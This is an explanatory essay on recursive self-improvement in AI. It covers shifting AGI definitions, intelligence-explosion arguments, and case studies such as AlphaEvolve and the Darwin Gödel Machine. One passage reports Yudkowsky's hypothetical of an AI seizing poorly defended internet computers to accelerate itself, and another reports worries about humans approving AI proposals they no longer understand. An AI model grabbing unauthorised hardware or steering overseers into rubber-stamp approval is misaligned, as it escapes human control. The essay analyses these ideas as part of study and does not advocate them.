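# Narrow and broad recursive self-improvement as goals of AI companies

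## From AGI to self-improving AI: the background

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build the next ones. The mathematician I. J. Good described a version of it in 1965, and for decades it interested mainly theorists. In 2025 and 2026, the companies that make the most capable models, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind, began to describe it as a goal or, in a weaker sense, as something they were already doing. It has partly replaced an older goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual work.

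### How a frontier model comes about

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of how the company uses its own models, divides the work of building one into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and oversee training, the long computation that adjusts a model's internal numbers to fit enormous amounts of data. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and work out which ideas to try next.

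OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how an improvement gets into a model. Suppose a researcher thinks that a new way of filtering the training data will make the model better at mathematics. People have to write an evaluation (a test of whether it does), build the software to try the idea at scale, and then watch the run for bugs and unsafe behaviour. If the idea passes these steps, it goes into the main training run of the next model. A failure at any step can hold up the rest, so a company that writes its code five times faster does not get its models five times sooner.

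The number of steps in AI R&D depends on how finely one divides the work. In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, divides it into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) and more than sixty tasks. These range from keeping a large cluster of chips working to judging whether a training recipe deserves a bigger trial.

According to Anthropic, breakthroughs like the Transformer, the network design behind all current frontier models, arrive years apart, and in between researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If that is right, a good deal of AI research is the kind of work that AI can already do. But Anthropic said in June 2026 that its models were still markedly worse than its staff at research judgement: choosing problems, knowing which results to trust and dropping dead ends.

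### Compute, software progress and effective compute

Models get better partly because companies devote more computing power, or compute, to them. Companies use compute to train models, run them and carry out experiments. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Compute also limits research, because many ideas that look good in a small trial fail in a large one, and researchers can only find out which by running the large trial.

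The other source of improvement is software progress: better algorithms, data and methods, which get more capability from the same compute. Researchers usually measure it by the compute it saves. If a given level of ability took 100 units of training compute last year and takes 25 this year, software has improved fourfold. Multiplying the two sources together gives effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × gain from software progress

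Say a company trains a model with 100 units of compute. A year later it has 300 units for a new model, and better methods make each unit four times as effective. Its effective compute is 300 × 4 = 1,200 units. The new model should be about as good as one trained with 1,200 units using last year's methods. The twelvefold gain combines a factor of three from chips and a factor of four from software.

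Actual estimates are of the same order, but they are very uncertain. Eli Lifland, in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, put growth in compute at 4.5 times a year and software progress at about 6.3 times, which together multiply effective compute by 28 a year. Anson Ho's best guess for software alone, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is about 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The range is so wide because companies often do not publish how much compute a model took, and models reach the top scores on standard tests too quickly for anyone to follow one test over many years.

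It is also unclear what the number measures. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if software efficiency grew tenfold each year, the later model's software should be about a million times more efficient. But the two designs do not look that different. Ho suggests that much of the gain came from better data, including data that larger models produce. DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from the larger model BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of the training compute.

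Scale may explain the rest. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI discusses, the advantage of a modern Transformer over an older design, the LSTM, grew with the size of the training run. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations and 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$. These runs were tiny, and applying the result to frontier models means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude, so it is suggestive at best.

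AI researchers could, in principle, speed up software progress without waiting for anyone to build more chips. But if a large share of that progress turns out to be a by-product of buying more chips, they could speed up less of it this way.

### Why AGI served poorly as a target

For most of their history OpenAI and DeepMind described their goal as AGI, but they defined it differently. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities ("And I mean all", he added in an interview reported in heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*). In February 2026 he proposed what Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* calls an "Einstein Test", which would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and check whether it arrives at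 general relativity. His co-founder Shane Legg has a much less demanding standard for "minimal AGI", which The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Legg associates new scientific theories and symphonies with "full AGI", which he expects some years later.

A system that did ordinary desk work as reliably as a typical employee, but had no body and never had an original scientific idea, would come close to minimal AGI and might qualify. It would clearly fail Hassabis's test. Whether it met OpenAI's definition would depend on whether nursing and plumbing count towards "most economically valuable work", and on whether doing a job as well as a person is enough, given that the charter uses the word "outperform".

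Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, catalogues such differences between definitions of AGI in *The term AGI is almost useless*. She writes that it once seemed possible that the differences would not matter in practice, because AI that improved smoothly from the level of a child to that of a doctoral graduate would meet all the definitions at about the same time. AI has instead improved unevenly. *A Definition of AGI* uses a well-educated adult as its standard and scores models in ten areas of cognition. It gave GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%, and found current models strong on knowledge but badly deficient in long-term memory.

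People who use the same definition of AGI can still disagree about whether a model meets it. Around the start of 2026, the writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, disagreed in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, partly because the model could not yet run a vending machine at a profit.

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither defined the term. It also shows that a model's score can depend heavily on how a test is run. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved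 its reasoning from one step to the next.

AGI forecasts are also hard to compare when definitions differ or are missing. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on whether such predictions can be graded, compares two of them. The *State of AI Report 2026* predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it. The expert panel LEAP gives a median date of 2050 and a strict definition, under which AGI must outperform experts in the top tenth at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of a person. The two forecasts come from different people, so definitions may not explain the whole 23-year gap, and nobody can say how much of it they explain.

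### The turn to AI that does AI research

In a livestream in October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was asked when AGI would happen. He called the term "hugely overloaded" and offered a different goal, a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes him as saying that the company would define what that meant "rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI".

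Others were also turning to recursive self-improvement. In December 2025 OpenAI published a post that treated it as a potential danger, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). By January 2026 the AI researcher Richard Socher was raising hundreds of millions of dollars for a start-up devoted to it, at a valuation of about $4 billion, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*. In April Altman rewrote OpenAI's principles, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the new version as less about AGI and more about power. Anthropic's account in June then prompted a burst of discussion on social media, and the Japanese company Sakana AI launched an "RSI Lab".

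The companies still talk about AGI. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) list three goals for OpenAI. The first is an automated AI researcher, and the third is "a personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. OpenAI's mission also still refers to AGI. But a personal AGI sounds more like a product than an endpoint, and the automated researcher is the goal with a target date.

A company might prefer self-improving AI to AGI as a goal because progress toward it is easier to measure. Nobody can say on what day AI will outperform people at most economically valuable work, and finding out would require a survey of the whole economy. But a company can track internally whether AI is doing its research, by measuring how much code models write, how many experiments each researcher runs and how many tasks agents (models that act on their own over many steps) finish without help.

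Companies also have a commercial reason to automate AI research, because faster research means an earlier next model. Altman and Pachocki expect AI doing AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years. If they are right, a company that automates late will probably be late with everything else. They give a different but compatible reason for automating, which is that alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, is hard, and they think their researchers will need AI to make enough progress on it.

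Measuring a target in-house is convenient, but it means the company both writes and grades the test. OpenAI relied on its own measurements when it announced in September 2026 that it had reached its first milestone, an automated "research intern".

### The same complaint about the new term

A May 2026 TechCrunch article, *RSI is the new AGI*, argued that the new term is as hard to define as the old one. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, calls recursive self-improvement "a continuum" on which everyone is making progress, though he adds that what people usually mean by it has not arrived. Toner objects that companies are merely using AI for as much as they can, whereas in the classic sense "there are no humans needed". In January, Axios had stretched the term further to cover models that keep learning after their training ends. That is a separate ability, because a model can learn new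 facts while in use without designing a successor.

The companies also disagree among themselves about what recursive self-improvement means. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, reports that some count any contribution by AI to improving models, while others mean AI that does the whole job autonomously, which has yet to happen. Under the broader definition, recursive self-improvement is years old. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the AP that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the next.

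Some critics suspect that the ambiguity is useful. In a June piece also called *RSI Is the New AGI*, the newsletter The Batch quotes the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who saw "some marketing" alongside "a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's account. It also quotes the analyst Michael Spencer, who noted that many of the latest very large seed rounds had gone to start-ups chasing this trend.

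The complaint is fair, but the two terms are vague in different ways. People who argue about AGI mostly disagree about how capable a system must be to count. "Recursive self-improvement" may refer to a working practice or to a future event, so a company can truthfully report progress in the practice while its audience thinks of the event. This confusion is easier to clear up, because the practice and the event can have separate names.

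In narrow recursive self-improvement, AI does a growing share of AI R&D, the engineering and research that produce AI models, so that better models arrive sooner. This definition doesn't specify where the process ends. In broad recursive self-improvement, each AI builds a more capable successor, in a self-sustaining loop that leads to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best humans in practically every intellectual field.

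## Broad recursive self-improvement: the argument for an intelligence explosion

The broad version is much older than the narrow one. The people who developed it had no capable AI to observe, so they argued from what intelligence is and what designing a machine involves. They also had different processes in mind, which matters when someone applies their conclusions to a company that trains neural networks.

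### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, so such a machine could design better machines. This would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that people often omit when they quote the passage.

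In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) expected people to build the first ultraintelligent machine, probably out of "vast artificial neural circuitry". He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and declined to guess what principles they would use. The intelligence explosion he described is therefore a succession of machines, each designing the next, and doesn't require any machine to rewrite itself.

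### Seed AI and the narrow keyhole

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, described the process as happening within a single program. He coined the term "seed AI", which LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines as an AGI that repeatedly rewrites its own source code without human intervention. He was using the term by June 2001, when *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) included a section on it. A seed AI can start out weak, as long as it is good enough at improving itself that one improvement leads to another. Good's machine, by contrast, has to surpass every living person before the intelligence explosion can begin.

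Yudkowsky set out what he expected to happen next in late 2008, during an online debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, explains the idea with a bond. If the owner spends the interest, total earnings grow in a straight line, where $m$ is the yearly payment and $t$ the number of years:

$y = mt$

If the owner reinvests it, growth depends on how much has already built up, and $m$ becomes a rate:

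$dy/dt = my$, which gives $y = e^{mt}$

A $100 bond at 10% earns $300 over thirty years if the owner spends the interest, and about $1,645 if the owner reinvests it every year. Human progress already compounds to some extent, because knowledge helps people find more knowledge, but the brains doing the work stay the same. An AI that improved its own thinking would also be reinvesting its gains in the brain doing the work.

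Yudkowsky concluded that self-improvement "should either flatline or blow up", as quoted in the Alignment Forum's entry on the subject. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, illustrates flatlining. Running it on its own code produces a faster compiler, but a second pass finds little or nothing more to improve. Self-improvement blows up when each improvement makes further ones possible, and the AI goes "foom", Yudkowsky's word for a sudden takeoff. Steady progress at a pace people could follow would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. Yudkowsky thought this unlikely and called it an "extremely narrow soft takeoff keyhole".

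He also described how a program might go from one state to the other. Suppose an AI running on a thousand processors is improving so slowly that its planned changes will take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rents more. If it used the new hardware badly, it might need 10,000 times the computing power to work ten times faster, but every later improvement would also run on the added hardware. Yudkowsky compared this to a pile of uranium, which behaves the same way as more is added until it suddenly sustains a chain reaction. He expected the decisive change to come when an AI could do AI theory well enough to rewrite a standard AI textbook.

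The argument's weak point is its claim that human-paced progress occupies only a narrow range of possible outcomes, the "keyhole". Yudkowsky wrote that no mathematics could predict the course of a takeoff, because of all the jumps, bottlenecks and lucky finds along the way. When a reader asked how he could then call any particular course unlikely, he replied that one can estimate the size of a target without knowing exactly where an asteroid will go. That is true, but it assumes that human-paced outcomes are a small target. Another reader pointed out that the bond equation contains no keyhole, since $m$ can take any value. At 3% a year capability doubles every 23 years, at 300% it doubles about every three months, and the equation allows any rate in between. Hanson expected improvements to accumulate slowly, with no sharp change. The width of the keyhole depends on how quickly improvements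 get harder to find, which can't be determined from the bond analogy.

### The Gödel machine

A program that edits itself might make a bad edit, and the damaged version would then make the next one. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that avoids this by changing itself only after it has proved that the change is useful.

A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, possibly a poor one, and a program that searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the costs of computation and the machine's own initial code. They also include a utility function, typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

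$u = \mathbb{E}[r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T]$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at the present step $t$, and $T$ is the last step of the machine's life. $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, given the current state of the machine and its environment. The searcher generates candidate rewrites along with candidate proofs. Once it proves that switching to some new code now gives higher utility than keeping the old code, the machine switches. The new code can replace anything, including the proof searcher.

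If the machine keeps its old code, it continues searching for a better rewrite. A proof that switching now has higher utility therefore also proves that waiting isn't worth it. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite is globally optimal, given the axioms and resources, so the machine can't get stuck by accepting a small improvement that blocks a larger one.

Because the machine makes only the rewrites it can prove useful, it misses many good ones. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine will miss some useful rewrites however much computing power it has. A realistic machine also misses any rewrite whose proof it can't find in the available time. The machine's optimality theorem doesn't guarantee that it will find good rewrites quickly, or at all, so it could run its poor problem solver forever.

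Schmidhuber thought his machines were well on the way to an intelligence explosion. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, was more cautious because implementation lagged so far behind the theory. The Gödel machine's method of improvement also differs greatly from how companies improve models today. It must prove that a change will help before making it, whereas researchers test a change, such as a new way of filtering training data, by trying it. The design gives good reason to think that a program can coherently rewrite every part of itself, but little reason to expect an explosion.

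### Chalmers and the proportionality thesis

The philosopher David Chalmers wanted to state the argument so that sceptics would have to say which step they rejected. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) distinguishes three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++.

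He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, and in 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years. He also adds the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, which could be a war, an energy shortage or a decision not to proceed. He thought the most likely defeaters were a lack of will or active prevention.

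The argument depends mostly on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, an AI 10% more intelligent than its predecessor could design a successor at least 10% more intelligent than the best its predecessor could design. Chalmers later wrote that the prospects for a full explosion may depend largely on this thesis, and that he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 published commentaries on his article had focused on it.

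### The argument in five premises

Taken together, these texts suggest an argument with five premises:

1. AI comes to match the best human designers of AI.
2. Designing AI is an intellectual task, so AI at that level can design AI better than itself.
3. Each gain makes the next at least as easy to reach.
4. No outside limit, such as a shortage of chips or a decision to stop, binds first.
5. Skill at designing AI brings skill at everything else intellectual.

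Therefore superintelligence follows quickly.

How quickly an intelligence explosion happens depends on how long the first round of improvement takes. If each AI is 10% more capable than the one before and, as in an illustration by Chalmers, superintelligence requires a hundredfold increase, getting there takes 49 generations. That is about four years at one month per generation, or about half a century at one year per generation. Chalmers bases his own "soon after" on the additional assumption that AI beyond the human level will run on hardware much faster than brains.

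If the first premise is false, people continue to design AI with AI's help. Models may still improve faster than before, which is narrow recursive self-improvement, but the process can't sustain itself. Superintelligence might still arrive by another route. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes recursive improvement as one of four possible pathways, alongside further scaling, new AI paradigms and large collectives of AI agents.

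If the second premise were false, and AI could match its designers but never design anything better than itself, there would be no series of ever more intelligent machines. There could still be very many copies of a top researcher, all working very fast. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He thinks this would come close to superintelligence even if no single step in its thinking were beyond a human. Dropping the second premise therefore weakens the argument less than one might expect.

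Dropping the third weakens the argument more, though how much depends on how gains get harder. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% improvement that leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, in which case the total gain never reaches 22%. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes such an outcome as the process fizzling out, perhaps leaving somewhat better AI of the same general kind. Suppose instead that the gains stay at 10% and each generation takes 10% longer than the last, starting from one month. The hundredfold increase then takes 88 years rather than four, so the argument still leads to superintelligence, but not quickly.

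The fourth premise concerns outside limits, which would let the loop start but then set its pace. If chips were the limit, capability would rise about as fast as companies could build and power more of them. Genewein and colleagues expect growth in any finite system to follow an S-shaped curve and eventually flatten, but nobody knows at what level of capability this would happen. The conclusion would still hold if growth flattened far above human ability, but not if it flattened just above it.

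The fifth premise is easy to overlook because Good defines his machine as one that already surpasses people at everything. A seed AI, or a model that a company trains to do AI research, might not. Chalmers separates a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, from the capacities people care about, such as doing science or making peace. If gains in the first don't bring gains in the others, the result is an explosion in programming ability and little else, which isn't superintelligence in the usual sense. His partial answer is that an AI that designs other AIs may not need to be good at medicine if it can build one that is.

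### Can intelligence create greater intelligence?

A creator doesn't have to be as intelligent as what it creates, since evolution has no intelligence and it produced people. But the same example also suggests a reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion would occur. If blind trial and error can produce intelligence given enough trials, the number of trials may matter as much as the designer's intelligence, and in AI research trials require compute.

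In Chalmers's version of Good's reasoning, people design the first machine that is more intelligent than they are. Because it is more intelligent, it is also a better designer, so it can design a machine more intelligent than any that people can design. Since people designed the first machine, that machine can design one more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor.

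Good's argument is valid if greater intelligence always makes a better designer. A teacher in the audience at one of Chalmers's talks in Berkeley questioned that premise with a parallel argument. A superteacher would be someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone would believe this, yet the argument has the same form as Good's. If Good's argument works, it must be because of some fact about designing AI that isn't true of teaching.

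Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better, and that the limits of the brain would cause diminishing returns in any case. AI design seems to differ from teaching because a designer can make the network larger, change its structure or train it on different data, while a teacher has to work with the brain the pupil already has. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children is not extendible, since "better sex", as he puts it, doesn't produce geniuses, but AI design is likely to be.

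An AI may not need to understand itself in order to improve itself. A reader of *Hard Takeoff* objected in 2008 that the core algorithm of a real AI would probably be small and already well optimised, while the mind itself would consist of a vast number of learned connections. Its complexity might then grow faster than its ability to understand itself. Today's models do consist largely of learned connections, as the reader expected. But people have improved these models for years without understanding them in detail, by changing the training and testing the result, and an AI could do the same.

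Selmer Bringsjord, commenting on Chalmers's article, raised a more technical objection. He argued that a machine limited to what ordinary computers can calculate could never create one that goes beyond that limit. Chalmers answered that superintelligence needn't go beyond it. If human thinking is computable, the same class of systems includes mice, apes and Einstein, and there is no reason to think that people are near the top of that class in intelligence.

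The best reason to accept the second premise is that human designers regularly produce a model better than their last one. An AI that matched them could do the same, and the model it improved on would be itself. This would fail only if human-level designers ran out of improvements just as they reached human-level AI, which would be a strange coincidence. But this reasoning supports only the first improvement. It doesn't show that the improved AI will find the next one as easy. Chalmers argues that it will by comparing Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who designs nothing of importance. But one exceptional inventor, who could draw on other people's mathematics and engineering, is weak evidence for a general law about intelligence.

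Direct evidence is still limited. In an informal trial, Conitzer asked an AI, as an ordinary user, to train the largest language model it could from scratch. It did the whole job from a single prompt. When he asked it to improve the model, it tried and evaluated various changes, with some success. The new model was still far less capable than the AI that had made it, which Conitzer attributes partly to his limited computing power. So AI can carry out many of the steps, but the trial doesn't show that it can build a better successor on its own.

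### A program or a research organisation

Improving a frontier model usually takes a new training run and many experiments beforehand. Yudkowsky's seed AI and the Gödel machine describe this process poorly, because they are single programs that rewrite their own code. The Alignment Forum's entry lists neural networks among the designs that would have a harder time improving themselves. From one generation to the next, a whole research organisation of AIs, people and machines improves, rather than a single program. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* surveys the ways AI might improve, including self-improving organisations, better hardware, learning and rewritten code.

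Several of the premises depend on whether the system that improves is a program or an organisation. A lone program has to be good at every part of AI design before the loop can start. In an organisation, people can do whatever the AI can't, so the loop can start much earlier, though it won't sustain itself until those people are no longer needed. Matching an organisation is also harder than matching a person. Good compared his machine with "any man however clever", but no single person designs a frontier model. An AI could be more intelligent than any researcher at a company and still be worse at designing models than the company as a whole. Genewein and colleagues therefore require a superintelligence to outperform large organisations of humans.

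An AI company also runs into external limits sooner than the AI Yudkowsky imagined. He contrasted the ancestors of humans, whose brains grew fivefold in about five million years, with an AI that might spread onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes. A company has to buy chips, find the electricity to run them and wait for training runs to finish.

Yudkowsky also argued that a thousand scientists who have read all the papers in a field between them and talk to each other are not equivalent to one scientist who has read everything and can connect it directly, just as four chimpanzees don't add up to a human. If he is right, adding more copies of an AI researcher would help less than making one of them more intelligent. But copies of an AI needn't communicate as slowly as people do, so a group of AIs may be at less of a disadvantage than a group of human scientists.

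With an organisation, it is also harder to say when the broad version has begun. In October 2026, at an event held by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group on the conditions under which recursive self-improvement should go ahead. Its members soon found that they had to define the term. AI already did enough of the work to speed up development of the next model, but people were still necessary for some steps. The group also considered a case in which AI does everything except supply the hardware and approve its own proposals. Conitzer worries that people in that arrangement might stop understanding the proposals but keep approving them because the AI argued that they were safe.

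## Narrow recursive self-improvement, and how to tell the two apart

Conitzer's working group struggled to say when the broad version begins. The narrow version is easier to recognise because it has only two conditions: AI does a growing share of AI R&D, and better models arrive sooner as a result. People can stay in charge, and the AI doesn't have to improve itself, since one model can help to train another.

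The two conditions need separate measures, because AI can take over most of the coding without the next model arriving any earlier. This can happen if researchers have already booked every chip for the next six months. Uplift is how many times faster researchers get their own work done with AI than without it. Acceleration is how many times faster model capabilities improve than in an earlier period.

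The first condition excludes much of what researchers call self-improvement. For example, a chatbot that corrects a mistake in its draft has improved an answer but hasn't done any AI R&D.

### Four questions

When someone reports that an AI "improves itself", four questions help to establish what has happened:

1. What does the AI improve: an answer, an agent's code, a model or the whole research process?
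2. Who sets the goals and judges the results?
3. Do the gains make the AI better at finding further gains?
4. Does progress speed up as a result?

Improvements differ in how long they last and how far they reach. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, notes that a refined answer is lost when the session ends, while changes to a harness can accumulate indefinitely. A harness is everything around a model that turns it into an agent, including its instructions, tools, memory and control code. A better harness helps a model do more without changing the model itself. A self-improvement loop that never changed the model would probably stall well short of superintelligence.

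Loop closure is how much of the cycle of improvement runs without people, and it depends on who sets the goals and judges the results. Chen and colleagues rank the signals that can replace human judgement, from formal proof checkers, the strongest, to a model's opinion of its own work, the weakest. They find that self-improvement has worked best where the signal is strongest. An AI can therefore go furthest alone on problems where a computer can check the answer, such as making a program run faster. But a company can't learn from a speed test whether speed was the right thing to work on, so people may still have to set the goals after they have stopped judging the results.

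The third question separates a feedback loop from ordinary automation. A faster training program saves the same amount of time whether a person or an AI wrote it. The saved compute can go toward more experiments, but the faster program doesn't make its author better at writing the next one.

Even gains that feed back may fail to speed up progress, because the next gain may be harder to find. The narrow version only requires models to arrive sooner than they would have without AI's help, and one permanent speed-up can achieve that. In the broad version, each gain has to help produce the next, all the way to superintelligence.

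### Six hard cases

Five of the cases below are real. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaEvolve, also from DeepMind, searches for better algorithms. GPT-5.3-Codex is an OpenAI coding model. The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² are research systems in which AI rewrites the code of AI agents. The last case is an imaginary lab that has automated all its research but whose gains fade.

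| Case | What does the AI improve? | Who sets goals and judges results? | Do gains help to find further gains? | Does progress speed up? | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | A network that plays board games | People choose the game; its rules decide who wins | Only at the game | No; perfect play is a ceiling | Neither |
| AlphaEvolve | Code for training, chips and data centres | People choose the problem; an automatic test scores each program | Very slightly | Slightly, with each improvement | Narrow |
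| GPT-5.3-Codex | A training run and the software around the model | OpenAI's staff | Probably, but OpenAI gives no measurement | OpenAI reports faster work but gives no figure | Narrow |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A coding agent's code | People choose the benchmark, which scores each agent | Yes, compared with a weak first agent | Not shown | Narrow, in miniature |
| AIDE² | A research agent's code | People choose the tasks; hidden tests score each agent | Unclear | No sign of it | Narrow, in miniature |
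| Automated lab | The whole research process | AI | Yes | At first, but then it slows | Narrow, unless superintelligence comes before the slowdown |

AlphaZero fits neither version, though it looks like the purest loop of the six. Chen and colleagues define self-play as training in which a model generates its own tasks or opponents. AlphaZero's network suggests moves, a search looks ahead to find better ones, and training adjusts the network to match what the search found. A stronger network makes the search stronger, which produces better games to learn from. No person has to judge the results, because the rules determine who won. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) mentions self-play among earlier work on self-improving AI. But people wrote AlphaZero's learning procedure, which stayed the same throughout, and skill at chess does not help design a better one.

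### Speeding up parts of the work

AlphaEvolve helps build its own successors. Gemini models propose programs, automatic evaluators run and score them, and the best ones go into the prompts for the next round. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, an operation that training repeats constantly. This made the routine 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The models that benefited included the ones AlphaEvolve runs on.

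The effect on the whole process was small. A routine that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so a 1% saving implies it took up only about a twentieth of training time. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than about 5%. Halving the training time would take 69 improvements that each saved 1%. Finishing training 1% sooner also doesn't make a Gemini model any better at finding the next improvement.

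AlphaEvolve also saves researchers' time, which may matter more. Google DeepMind reports that optimising such a routine took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update a year later, describes the system as a regular tool for designing the company's next generation of AI chips. The system also found better rules for managing a cache (fast temporary storage) in two days, a job that had taken people months. This is narrow recursive self-improvement if it brings better models sooner, and a 1% cut in training time suggests it does, slightly. People still choose the problems, and the method works only where they can write an automatic test.

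OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) makes a bolder claim, that GPT‑5.3‑Codex is the company's "first model that was instrumental in creating itself". In practice, early versions helped staff build later ones. Researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training run, track patterns in it and propose fixes. Engineers used it to adapt the harness and find the causes of bugs. When one researcher wanted to know whether the new model got more done per turn, Codex wrote simple classifiers, ran them over all the session logs and produced a report.

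In each of these examples, people decided what to do and used the results. The work covers more of the research process than AlphaEvolve's does, and a better coding model should be better at it, so some feedback is likely. But OpenAI supports its claim of "powerful acceleration" with examples and gives no figure for how much sooner the model was ready.

### Agents that rewrite agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with experiments. Zhang and colleagues started with one simple coding agent, a fixed language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants. That agent reads its test logs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still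 edit code.

Keeping the whole archive matters because a change that lowers the score may prove useful later. The line of agents that led to the best one on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks from real software projects, included two such drops. After 80 rounds, the score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The improvements were ones a human engineer might make, such as editing a few lines instead of replacing a whole file, or attempting a task several times and choosing the best result. They also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

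To test whether the agents' gains helped produce further gains, Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent did all the rewriting. This version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off, and the full system overtook it. So agents that had become better at coding were also better at improving agents. But the original agent was deliberately basic, so the experiment shows only that a good coder is better at improving agents than a poor one.

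The model and the rules for choosing and keeping agents stayed fixed. Some later systems relax the restriction on the rules. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents also makes the procedure for modifying agents editable. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive a whole family of agents is. This measure is more relevant to the third question, because the highest-scoring agent may not have the best descendants.

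AIDE², which Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues built at the company Weco AI (*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, 2026), applies the idea to AI research itself. It has two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent has a fixed budget to improve some code, such as a program that trains a model, and it sees a public score as it works. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent. Each new version's grade is its average score on data that the research agent never sees, and the system adopts the version only if it beats the best grade so far. Because the budget is fixed, a higher grade has to come from a better method rather than a larger budget.

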